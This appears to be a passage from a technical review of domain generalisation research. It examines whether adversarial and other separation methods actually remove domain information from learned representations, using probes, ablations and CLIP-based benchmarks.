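Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That seems slightly too harsh for JAT, which beat ERM in all ten rows of the table, by 0.5 to 4.1 points, whereas DANN scored below ERM on average in DomainBed. The rows are not independent, because eight of them reuse two datasets, and the table gives no error bars. Still, JAT's gain of about three points in unfamiliar kitchens, with equal tuning, is better than most results for adversarial methods.

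JAT's gain over ERM is small compared with the gap that remains. With video and audio, JAT recovers about 28% of the difference between ERM and a model trained on data from the test kitchen. When the unseen domain is humans, animals or cartoon figures, it recovers about 3%. Several methods without a domain adversary also did better than JAT. For instance, a method that adds self-supervised puzzles to training reached 78.2% on motor faults.

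It is also unclear how much of JAT's gain comes from removing domain information. Dong and colleagues trained on one kitchen at a time and tested on the others. JAT still beat ERM, by 53.5% to 51.3%, even though a kitchen classifier would have had no other kitchens to distinguish in training. Some of the gain may therefore come from regularisation, as Ganin and colleagues suspected of DANN in 2015.

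A cleaner test trains the same network with and without the domain objective and changes nothing else. Kortz, Paar and colleagues (2026) did this in *PINSIGHT* for a wireless-sensing model, which infers physical movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals. They trained one version with DANN, one with MMD, one with a contrastive loss and one with no domain objective. The DANN and contrastive versions performed about as well as the version with no domain objective, and the MMD version did worst. All four did well in an unseen room and much worse when the router's position changed. Earlier work on the same task had attributed its system's success across rooms to adversarial training but had not tested the same model without an adversary. Kortz and colleagues think the network had already learned to ignore the room from the variety of conditions in the training data.

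## Measurements of what the representation retains

Researchers have to examine a representation directly to learn what training did to it. Accuracy on an unseen domain cannot show whether a method separated content from domain factors, as JAT's gain after training on a single kitchen illustrates. The tools for examining representations sometimes give conflicting results.

### Probes, distances, swaps and scores

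The most common tool is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the domain from a frozen encoder's output vectors. If the probe does better than chance on held-out images, the representation still contains domain information. If it does not, the information may be gone, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Label shift can also raise a probe's accuracy at predicting the domain. Suppose an encoder for PACS kept the class of each image and nothing else. On a test set with equal numbers of images from the four domains, a probe could still predict the domain with 34% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, because people are most common among the photos and horses among the sketches. Researchers can avoid this by testing the probe separately within each class or by balancing the classes across domains.

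Distances between domains, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, don't require training a classifier, but many depend on the scale of the vectors. Dividing every vector by 10 would cut squared distances by a factor of 100, yet a probe could recover as much domain information as before. Researchers can also test two-code models by swapping codes, and can compute a disentanglement score on datasets with known factors.

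| Measurement | Sign of separation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the domain | A new classifier does no better than guessing | Information too complex for the probe |
| Distance between domains | The distance is close to zero | Differences the distance ignores, or a mere shrinking of all vectors |
| Code swapping | The decoded image has one input's object and the other's style | Style in the content code that the decoder ignores |
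| Disentanglement score | Each known factor has its own part of the code | Factors nobody has labelled, or a factor spread over several coordinates |

All four describe only the domains whose images the researcher feeds in.

### A fresh probe after adversarial training

Adversarial training already produces one possible measurement of what the representation retains, the accuracy of the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether it can replace a probe. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with gradient reversal, as in DANN, tried to predict the author's race (which the dataset infers from location and wording), gender or age. They balanced all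 the labels, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

After 50 passes through the data on the emoji task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, as if the encoder had removed it completely. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other tasks gave similar results, with the adversary always near 50%:

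| Task | Attribute | New probe, no adversary in training | New probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

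Adversarial training removed some information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. The adversary probably does worse than the probe because it learns from a representation that keeps changing, while the probe learns from a fixed one. An adversary's accuracy may therefore be at chance only because the encoder changes faster than the adversary can learn. New probes also recovered the attributes from the training tweets, with 58% to 64% accuracy, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

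Stronger adversaries did not eliminate the leakage. Five adversaries lowered the recovery of race on the emoji task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Tripling the adversary's weight raised recovery to 60.2%. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, a larger adversary increased the leakage.

Later work mostly agrees. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) made it a rule that information counts as removed only if the adversary still fails after further training on the frozen representation. In *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (2022), which uses recordings of brain activity, the adversary stayed at chance while a separate classifier, refitted after every epoch, measured the information that still leaked. This leak shrank during training when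 the adversary's weight was high. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered a considerable amount of information with logistic regression, though usually less as the adversary grew stronger.

Training an encoder to fool the adversary can also remove the wrong features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves this for a simplified encoder whose trainable part is linear. The problem arises because a classifier that learns to detect a concept tends to use other features that correlate with it. In PACS, for example, a domain classifier could recognise sketches partly by the scarcity of houses. An encoder that removed information about houses to fool it would lose object content and might keep some of the style.

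Distance measures can miss information that a probe finds in the same vectors. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied 13 models trained on labelled skin-lesion images from one collection and unlabelled images from another, with an adversary to make the two indistinguishable. Eight standard measures of how unusual an image looks, five of them based on distance, failed to tell the collections apart, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.45, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. New probes scored between 0.72 and 0.81. The models also had a penalty on overlap between a lesion code and a context code, and raising its weight from 0 to 5 did not lower the probes' scores.

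### Information that the classifier ignores

A successful probe shows that domain information is present, and the label classifier may still make no use of it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this with a simple construction. Take an encoder $\phi$ and classifier $w$, add any extra information $q(x)$ to the vector, and let the new classifier skip it:

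$$\phi'(x) = (\phi(x),\, q(x)), \qquad w'(u, v) = w(u)$$

An encoder can add the domain label to its representation without changing any class prediction, provided the classifier ignores the label. Probes on PACS and OfficeHome could then identify the domain perfectly. In general, predictions can establish a property of the representation only if every permitted pair of encoder and classifier with those predictions has that property. Separation of object content from domain factors does not meet this condition, so no accuracy score on any domain can prove that it happened.

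The construction is artificial, but ordinary networks also keep a lot of information that their task does not require. Sevetlidis trained a network only to detect smiles in the CelebA face photos. Linear probes on its unmodified vectors scored 0.975 for hats and 0.973 for glasses, where 0.5 is chance.

If a representation is independent of the domain, no classifier that takes it as input can use the domain. It is therefore good evidence of separation when a strong probe predicts the domain no better than chance. A probe that does better than chance shows that domain information remains, but not whether that information affects the classifier's predictions. Testing that requires changing the domain factor and checking whether the prediction changes, which is close to what Goel and colleagues did with their translated images.

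### More invariance, less label information

Removing all domain information may also cost accuracy. In June 2026, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, studied what happens as class-conditional invariance has to hold across more domains. For a set $K$ of training domains, they consider an encoder that maximises

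$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I(Z; D \mid Y, D \in \{i,j\})$$

where $Z$ is the representation, $Y$ the label, $D$ the domain, and $i$ and $j$ run over $K$. Each term in the sum is the information that $Z$ gives about which of two domains an image came from, once the class is known. It is zero exactly when class-conditional invariance holds for that pair.

Adding domains to $K$ adds terms to the sum, and none can be negative. The objective therefore cannot rise for any encoder, and neither can its maximum. If the best encoder for each set achieves exact invariance, every penalty is zero and the maximum is simply the label information. So for a larger set $K'$ that contains $K$,

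$$I(Z^*_{K'};Y) \le I(Z^*_K;Y)$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when content that looks the same in every domain fully determines the label. The proof also treats $I(Z;Y)$ as unchanged when a domain is added, which requires fixed class proportions. Suppose two domains have a 90/10 class split and a third domain of the same size has a 50/50 split. A representation that identifies the class perfectly carries 0.47 bits about the label in the first two domains and 0.78 bits in all three combined.

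Discarding information that predicts the training labels can also help, as when an encoder drops colour on Coloured MNIST. It hurts when a discarded feature is useful in some domains and the new domain resembles those. In an example from the proofs, one feature equals the label in two domains and is noise in two others, where a second feature equals the label instead. If the noise is a fair coin flip, the best code that is invariant across all four domains is the sum of the two features, which allows 75% accuracy. Two separate codes, each invariant within its own pair of domains, allow 100% if the model can tell which one applies to an image.

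Nguyen and colleagues built their method, MESSI, on this idea. MESSI has six small networks, called experts, and a router that weights their outputs for each image. Each expert aligns mainly the domains and classes that the router sends to it. The alignment uses no adversary. Its loss is based on optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one set of vectors into another.

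They varied the weight of this loss from 0 to 10 on one PACS split and ran a domain probe within each class:

| Alignment weight | Distance between training domains | Domain probe | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

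Accuracy peaked when the probe still identified the domain 89.5% of the time, so the 2.5-point gain did not depend on removing most of the domain information. Stronger alignment lowered accuracy. At the largest weight, both the probe's accuracy and the accuracy on the unseen domain were close to chance, which is 33% for three training domains and 14% for seven classes. The encoder had probably learned to give nearly every image the same vector, which satisfies class-conditional invariance almost perfectly.

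The distance and the probe both looked best at the setting where the model was useless. The smallest non-zero weight halved the distance but barely changed the probe's result. Identifying 0.01 as the right weight required labels from the unseen domain.

This is indirect evidence about DANN. The loss of an ideal domain classifier has an upper limit, whereas a transport cost keeps falling as vectors shrink. The same weight therefore has different effects in the two methods, and an adversarial sweep might peak or collapse at different weights.

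Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of adding domains, using MNIST digits whose rotation and relationship between colour and label vary by domain. They raised the number of domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed. CORAL with a weight of 1 peaked at 72.0% accuracy with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with 17. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. MESSI peaked at 75.3%, about the most that digit shape allows when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and fell to 73.5% with 17 domains. CORAL's larger drop at the larger weight fits the theorem, though CORAL aligns whole domains and not classes. The comparison has no run without alignment, so some of the decline may have another cause, such as fewer images per domain.

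### The last layer

Retraining part of a network can show whether a representation holds the content that a new domain requires. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression or: ERM May Already Learn Features Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, froze encoders trained with ERM and fitted a new linear last layer on labelled data from the test domain, which gave very good accuracy there. They concluded that ERM already learns sufficient features and that the weak point is the classifier on top. Johansson and colleagues had traced DANN's failure on digits to the classifier as well.

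Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, then refitted the last layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to about 93%, which matched or beat methods that train the whole network for robustness. The encoder had already represented the birds well, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

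If this holds generally, adversarial training changes the encoder, which is the part of the network that least needs changing. Removing background information from the vector would also stop the last layer from using it, but it could remove object content too, a risk that reweighting the last layer avoids. A follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), used last-layer retraining to compare encoders. Encoders trained with ERM were about as good as those trained with specialised robustness methods, while the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

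Retraining does not solve domain generalisation, however. It needs labels from the test domain or examples that break the spurious correlation, and a researcher with no sketches in the data has neither. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested retraining on data that included medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The encoder may also fail to learn good features. When Mahon and colleagues trained encoders on simple shapes, new classifiers often could not predict the right factors from the codes of unfamiliar combinations.

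### The same network without the adversary

A gain in accuracy is evidence for separation only if the same architecture does worse when it trains without the separating loss. Kortz and colleagues ran this check, but most papers compare their full method with plain ERM, which changes several things at once. The experiments on MESSI show how much this can matter. On PACS, the full method reached 90.9% and ERM with the same pretrained transformer 86.2%, a gain of 4.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues also trained the version with experts under four combinations of losses:

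| Losses besides the label loss | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Losses that keep the experts distinct and in balanced use | 86.9% | 90.9% |

The experts alone, without alignment, account for 2.9 of the 4.7 points. Alignment adds 4.0 points, but only when the other losses are present. Aligning every domain and class with every expert, instead of letting the router choose, gave 87.1%, lower than the result without alignment.

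The skin-lesion study lacks such a control, as Tran states. Its only comparison is an ordinary ResNet-50, on which the probes scored between 0.977 and 0.998, against 0.72 to 0.81 for the adversarial models. The adversary may not have caused this difference, because the ordinary network's vector has 2,048 numbers and the adversarial models' vector has 16, and the architecture and training recipe also differ. A short vector may hold less domain information whatever the loss. Tran writes that isolating the adversary's effect requires a non-adversarial model with the same architecture and a 16-number vector, and none was available. The study therefore establishes that domain information survived, but not how much the adversary removed.

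A study from March 2026 did remove the separating part. He, Li and Chen (2026), in *FlowComposer*, examined Troika, an earlier model based on CLIP that recognises new combinations of familiar attributes and objects, such as a green apple after training on red apples and green bananas. Modules called disentanglers give Troika one code for the attribute and another for the object. He and colleagues tested for leaks by naming the object from the attribute code, then trained Troika again without the disentanglers. The last two rows give the harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar and new combinations:

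| | MIT-States (everyday objects) | UT-Zappos (shoes) | C-GQA (varied scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object named from the object code | 45.2% | 63.2% | 17.3% |
| Object named from the attribute code | 3.9% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Object named at random | 0.5% | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Harmonic mean with disentanglers | 39.2% | 55.4% | 29.7% |
| Harmonic mean without disentanglers | 36.8% | 51.4% | 28.0% |

The disentanglers improved accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.0 points, even though the attribute code retained some information about the object, so incomplete separation can evidently help. The control is imperfect because removing the disentanglers also removes their parameters, and He and colleagues ran a size-matched comparison only for another part of their system. Troika's disentanglers also train without an adversary, and the test covers new combinations of familiar factors, which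 is easier than an unseen domain.

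## Separation in large pretrained models

Most recent methods for domain generalisation start from CLIP, which changes both what separation can achieve and what a test on an unseen domain measures. CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together on about 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. This lets CLIP classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. On PACS this gives about 96% accuracy, compared with about 86% for ERM with a ResNet-50.

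The held-out sketches may therefore resemble images in the encoder's training data. Adversarial training could also remove more useful knowledge from CLIP than from the small networks on which Ganin and colleagues tested DANN. CLIP has learned how thousands of objects look in hundreds of styles, and an adversary that removes style information may remove some of that knowledge too.

### Test domains that pretraining has covered

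Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how much CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings depends on training on such images. They trained some CLIP models only on 57 million natural images from LAION, and others on equally large random samples of LAION, in which an estimated 8% to 14% of the images were renditions such as drawings. The models trained without renditions generalised significantly worse across styles at every dataset size. Son, Zhao and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, describe the accuracy of the models trained without renditions as similar to that of models trained only on ImageNet.

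Pretrained weights can leak information about the test data. Training from scratch would avoid this, but PACS and VLCS are too small for it, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned without labels and leak less.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning follows what CLIP already knew

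Having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee that a model learned them well. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared two predictors of whether a fine-tuned model classifies a test image correctly. One was the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, which predicted accuracy only weakly. The other was an alignment score, the cosine similarity between the image's vector $\phi(x)$ and the text vector $t_y$ of its correct label before any fine-tuning:

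$$\text{alignment}(x, y) = \frac{\langle \phi(x),\, t_y\rangle}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_y\rVert}$$

This score strongly predicted accuracy, which was close to 0 for images with low scores and close to 100% for images with high scores.

Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test images of five DomainBed datasets by this score and compared methods on each part. All the methods started from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

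| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CORAL, the only method in the comparison that aligns domains with each other, did slightly worse than ERM on both kinds of image, and both methods did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. MIRO and CLIPood, which are designed to keep the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one, did much better. The study did not include an adversarial method.

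Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. They call the poorly aligned images "out-of-pretraining", which is a little misleading because a low alignment score does not mean that similar images were missing from the pretraining data. Some of these images are also harder to classify, often because the object is small. Accuracy on them was 28 points lower for CLIPood and 15 points lower even for the model trained on the test domain, so difficulty may explain about half of CLIPood's drop.

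### CLIP-DCA

In August 2025, Son and colleagues proposed CLIP-DCA, a method that makes CLIP's encoders better at recognising domains and removes domain information only from the final class decision. They expected that a model has to recognise a style before it can learn to ignore it, and that making the whole encoder invariant to domain would erase useful features.

To test this on less familiar data, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 33 datasets, from ImageNet's own validation images to PACS sketches, aircraft models and tissue samples. They ranked the datasets by how unfamiliar they are relative to ImageNet, using the average of an image score and a class-name score. This average had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.10 for the image score alone and −0.61 for the class-name score alone. The ranking therefore mostly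 reflects unfamiliar classes, so a gain on the most unfamiliar datasets is only partly a gain on new domains.

Son and colleagues also tried to imitate a model that had never trained on certain domains. They attached a classifier that distinguishes DomainNet images from random noise, and used DANN's gradient reversal layer to train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. They also trained on 595,000 captioned images to preserve CLIP's general abilities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.0% on DomainNet's clipart, from 57.9% to 45.5% on its sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on quickdraw. Average accuracy on the 33 test datasets, which do not include DomainNet, also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. The result only approximates a model that has never seen these domains, since it still classifies 45.5% of sketches correctly among 345 classes.

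CLIP-DCA's training has the following steps:

1. LLaVA, a model that processes both images and text, generates 512 style names, such as "pixel art".
2. Stable Diffusion 3 generates eight images in each style, 4,096 in total, from prompts that name no object class.
3. LLaVA writes a description of each style.
4. A new domain head on CLIP's image encoder learns to match the generated images to these descriptions. The text encoder also learns to match LLaVA's internal representation of each style.
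5. The original class head learns ImageNet's labels, while a separation loss reduces the correlation between the outputs of the two heads.

At test time, the model uses only the class head and the text encoder. The separation loss uses only the diagonal of a correlation matrix, so the class head's output can still depend on the domain in ways the loss does not measure.

The table gives average accuracy on the 33 datasets for models that started from the unlearned CLIP, which scored 45.5% before fine-tuning:

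| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

DANN, which imposes invariance on the whole encoder, scored 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than plain fine-tuning, and CLIP-DCA scored 3.1 to 5.0 points higher. DANN also did worse than plain fine-tuning on the original CLIP. Some of the paper's other comparisons with plain fine-tuning and DANN are less even, because only CLIP-DCA was trained with the captions.

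An ablation supports the claim that separation causes the gain. Training the domain head on style descriptions without the separation loss gave 49.1% accuracy, about the same as plain fine-tuning, and adding the loss raised this to 50.8%. With LLaVA's representations included, the separation loss raised accuracy from 49.0% to 52.1%. None of these runs used separation without domain awareness, so they don't show that separation requires it.

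The size of the gain is less certain. Son and colleagues compared loss weights by average accuracy on the same 33 datasets and reported the best result. Across the settings they tried, accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 52.1%, and a typical setting gave about 50.5%, 1.5 points more than plain fine-tuning. The competing methods used the default settings from their published code.

### Separation through text

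A photographed horse and a sketched horse look different, but the word "horse" applies equally to both. Several methods therefore use language to define content. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on PACS in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. Even when they wrote detailed captions that included each image's style, the text embeddings contained almost no information about the domain, while the image encoders they tested, including CLIP's, retained a lot.

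Cheng, Xu and colleagues introduced PADG in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*. They used GPT-3 to describe each class, separating stable traits, such as a horse's body shape, from variable ones, such as its colour or background. These descriptions guide the training of prompts, while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. PADG's adversary is a worst-case search like that of Mądry and colleagues, without a domain classifier. It changes the mean and variance of feature channels to raise the label loss as much as possible, and the prompts then learn to give the original and altered images similar representations.

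With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, PADG averaged 78.7% on the five DomainBed datasets, against 72.2% for ERM. The adversarial step accounts for about 0.8 points of that gain. On three of the datasets, detailed GPT-3 descriptions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.4%, and restricting them to domain-invariant traits raised it only to 76.6%. ERM is a weak baseline here. Lyou and colleagues report 75.7% for a linear classifier on the same frozen encoder, which would cut PADG's gain from 6.5 to 3.0 points.

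Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, keep the domain information and use no adversary. Their method, GuiDG, trains a separate text prompt for each training domain, then weights the prompts for each image while it fine-tunes the image encoder. GuiDG raised the average on the same five datasets from 75.3% to 76.3% when added to ERM with weight averaging, and from 78.3% to 78.7% when added to CLIPood. On ImageNet data, it gained 1.7 points with real domains and 1.6 points when the researchers split one domain at random into four artificial ones. Most of the gain may therefore come from combining several prompts rather than from the domain information in them.

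Lyou and colleagues make the strongest use of text. They give each class a fixed anchor, the CLIP text vector for "a photo of a [class]", and train an image encoder to place every image near its anchor. A further loss compresses each class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \bar{z}_k \rVert$$

where $\bar{z}_k$ is the average vector of class $k$ in a batch of training images and $K$ is the number of classes in the batch. All image vectors have length 1, so the average has length 1 only if they all point the same way. If half the horses were photographs, the other half were sketches, and the two groups were at right angles, the average would have length 0.71. Minimising the loss brings them together without domain labels or an adversary. It approaches class-conditional invariance by collapsing each class, and the distinct anchors stop the classes from collapsing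 into one another.

This method averaged 86.3% with CLIP's ViT-B/16, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method. With a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, it averaged 75.4%, compared with 64.0% for a linear classifier and 68.3% for the best earlier methods. Contamination is unlikely to explain the ResNet-50 result on PACS, because replacing CLIP's text vectors with random anchors lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 95.5%. The text vectors mattered much more on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Random anchors lowered accuracy there from 58.3% to 36.4%.

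The gains may not come entirely from better generalisation to new domains. With CLIP, the method reached 75.8% accuracy on DomainNet, while Teterwak and colleagues reached 70.4% by training OpenCLIP on the test domain itself. The pretrained weights and training recipes differed between the two, but compressing each class probably also improves classification within a domain.

### Adversarial prompts that generate images

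*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial objective to create new domains. Its method, PAPT, first learns a prompt for each class from the training images. It then learns style prompts for a diffusion model, starting from a small bank of named styles such as watercolour and oil painting. PAPT trains each new style prompt to generate images that differ from every style in the bank but remain recognisable as their class, then adds the prompt to the bank. Unlike DANN's adversary, this objective increases the differences between domains.

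They trained a ResNet-18 on one PACS style at a time and tested it on the other three. Average accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 49.3% for ERM and 71.1% for the best earlier method. In their ablation, a network trained without generated images scored 46.6%. Images from a simple prompt raised this to 58.8%, and learned class prompts with named styles raised it to 66.3%. The adversarial style prompts added 6.4 points, about a quarter of the total gain. Most of the remaining gain comes from the diffusion model, which was very probably trained on web images in all four PACS styles.

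| Method | Encoder and test | Baseline | Result | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-DCA | Unlearned CLIP ViT-B/32, 33 datasets | Plain fine-tuning, 49.0% | 52.1% | None (only in the unlearning) |
| PADG | CLIP ViT-B/16, five datasets | ERM, 72.2% | 78.7% | Worst-case style changes |
| GuiDG | CLIP ViT-B/16, five datasets | ERM with weight averaging, 75.3% | 76.3% | None |
| Text anchors | CLIP ViT-B/16, five datasets | Linear classifier, 75.7% | 86.3% | None |
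| PAPT | ResNet-18, PACS, one training style | ERM, 49.3% | 72.7% | Style prompts that differ from known styles |

### Where pretraining does not reach

These results may mean that separation adds only a little to an encoder already pretrained on very broad data. PADG beat the best earlier method in its comparison by 0.6 points. On PACS, text anchors improved on a linear classifier by only 1.3 points, from 97.2% to 98.5%. Pretraining supplies most of the accuracy, as it did in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues on synthetic shapes.

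The other interpretation is that separation becomes necessary where pretraining gives little help. TerraIncognita, the collection of wildlife photos, is a good test because the search for duplicates found none of its images in LAION-400M. Zero-shot CLIP scores only about 33% on it. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, the best method reached 58.5%, while a model trained on the test domain reached 92.4%. PADG improved on ERM by 7.0 points on this dataset, and text anchors raised accuracy from 57.3% to 75.1%. CLIP-DCA's advantage over plain fine-tuning also grew as the datasets became less familiar.

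The evidence that separation is necessary is weaker on the most unfamiliar datasets. After unlearning, CLIP-DCA only stayed close to the zero-shot model on these datasets, so separation prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning but added little accuracy. With the original CLIP, every method that updated the whole network did worse than zero-shot, although CLIP-DCA lost less accuracy than the others. Methods that train a few additional parameters and leave the rest of CLIP unchanged did best, gaining 1% to 2%.

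A conclusive test would need images that cannot have been in the pretraining data, such as a hospital's private scans or photographs taken after the data were collected. In 2026, Lyou and colleagues came closer to this by repeating their comparison with DINOv2, which trains without labels or captions. Most methods performed about as well as a linear classifier, while text anchors still performed clearly better. But DINOv2 also learned from a very large image collection, so this controls for leaked labels better than for leaked images. They write that leakage in the benchmarks still obscures the true gains.
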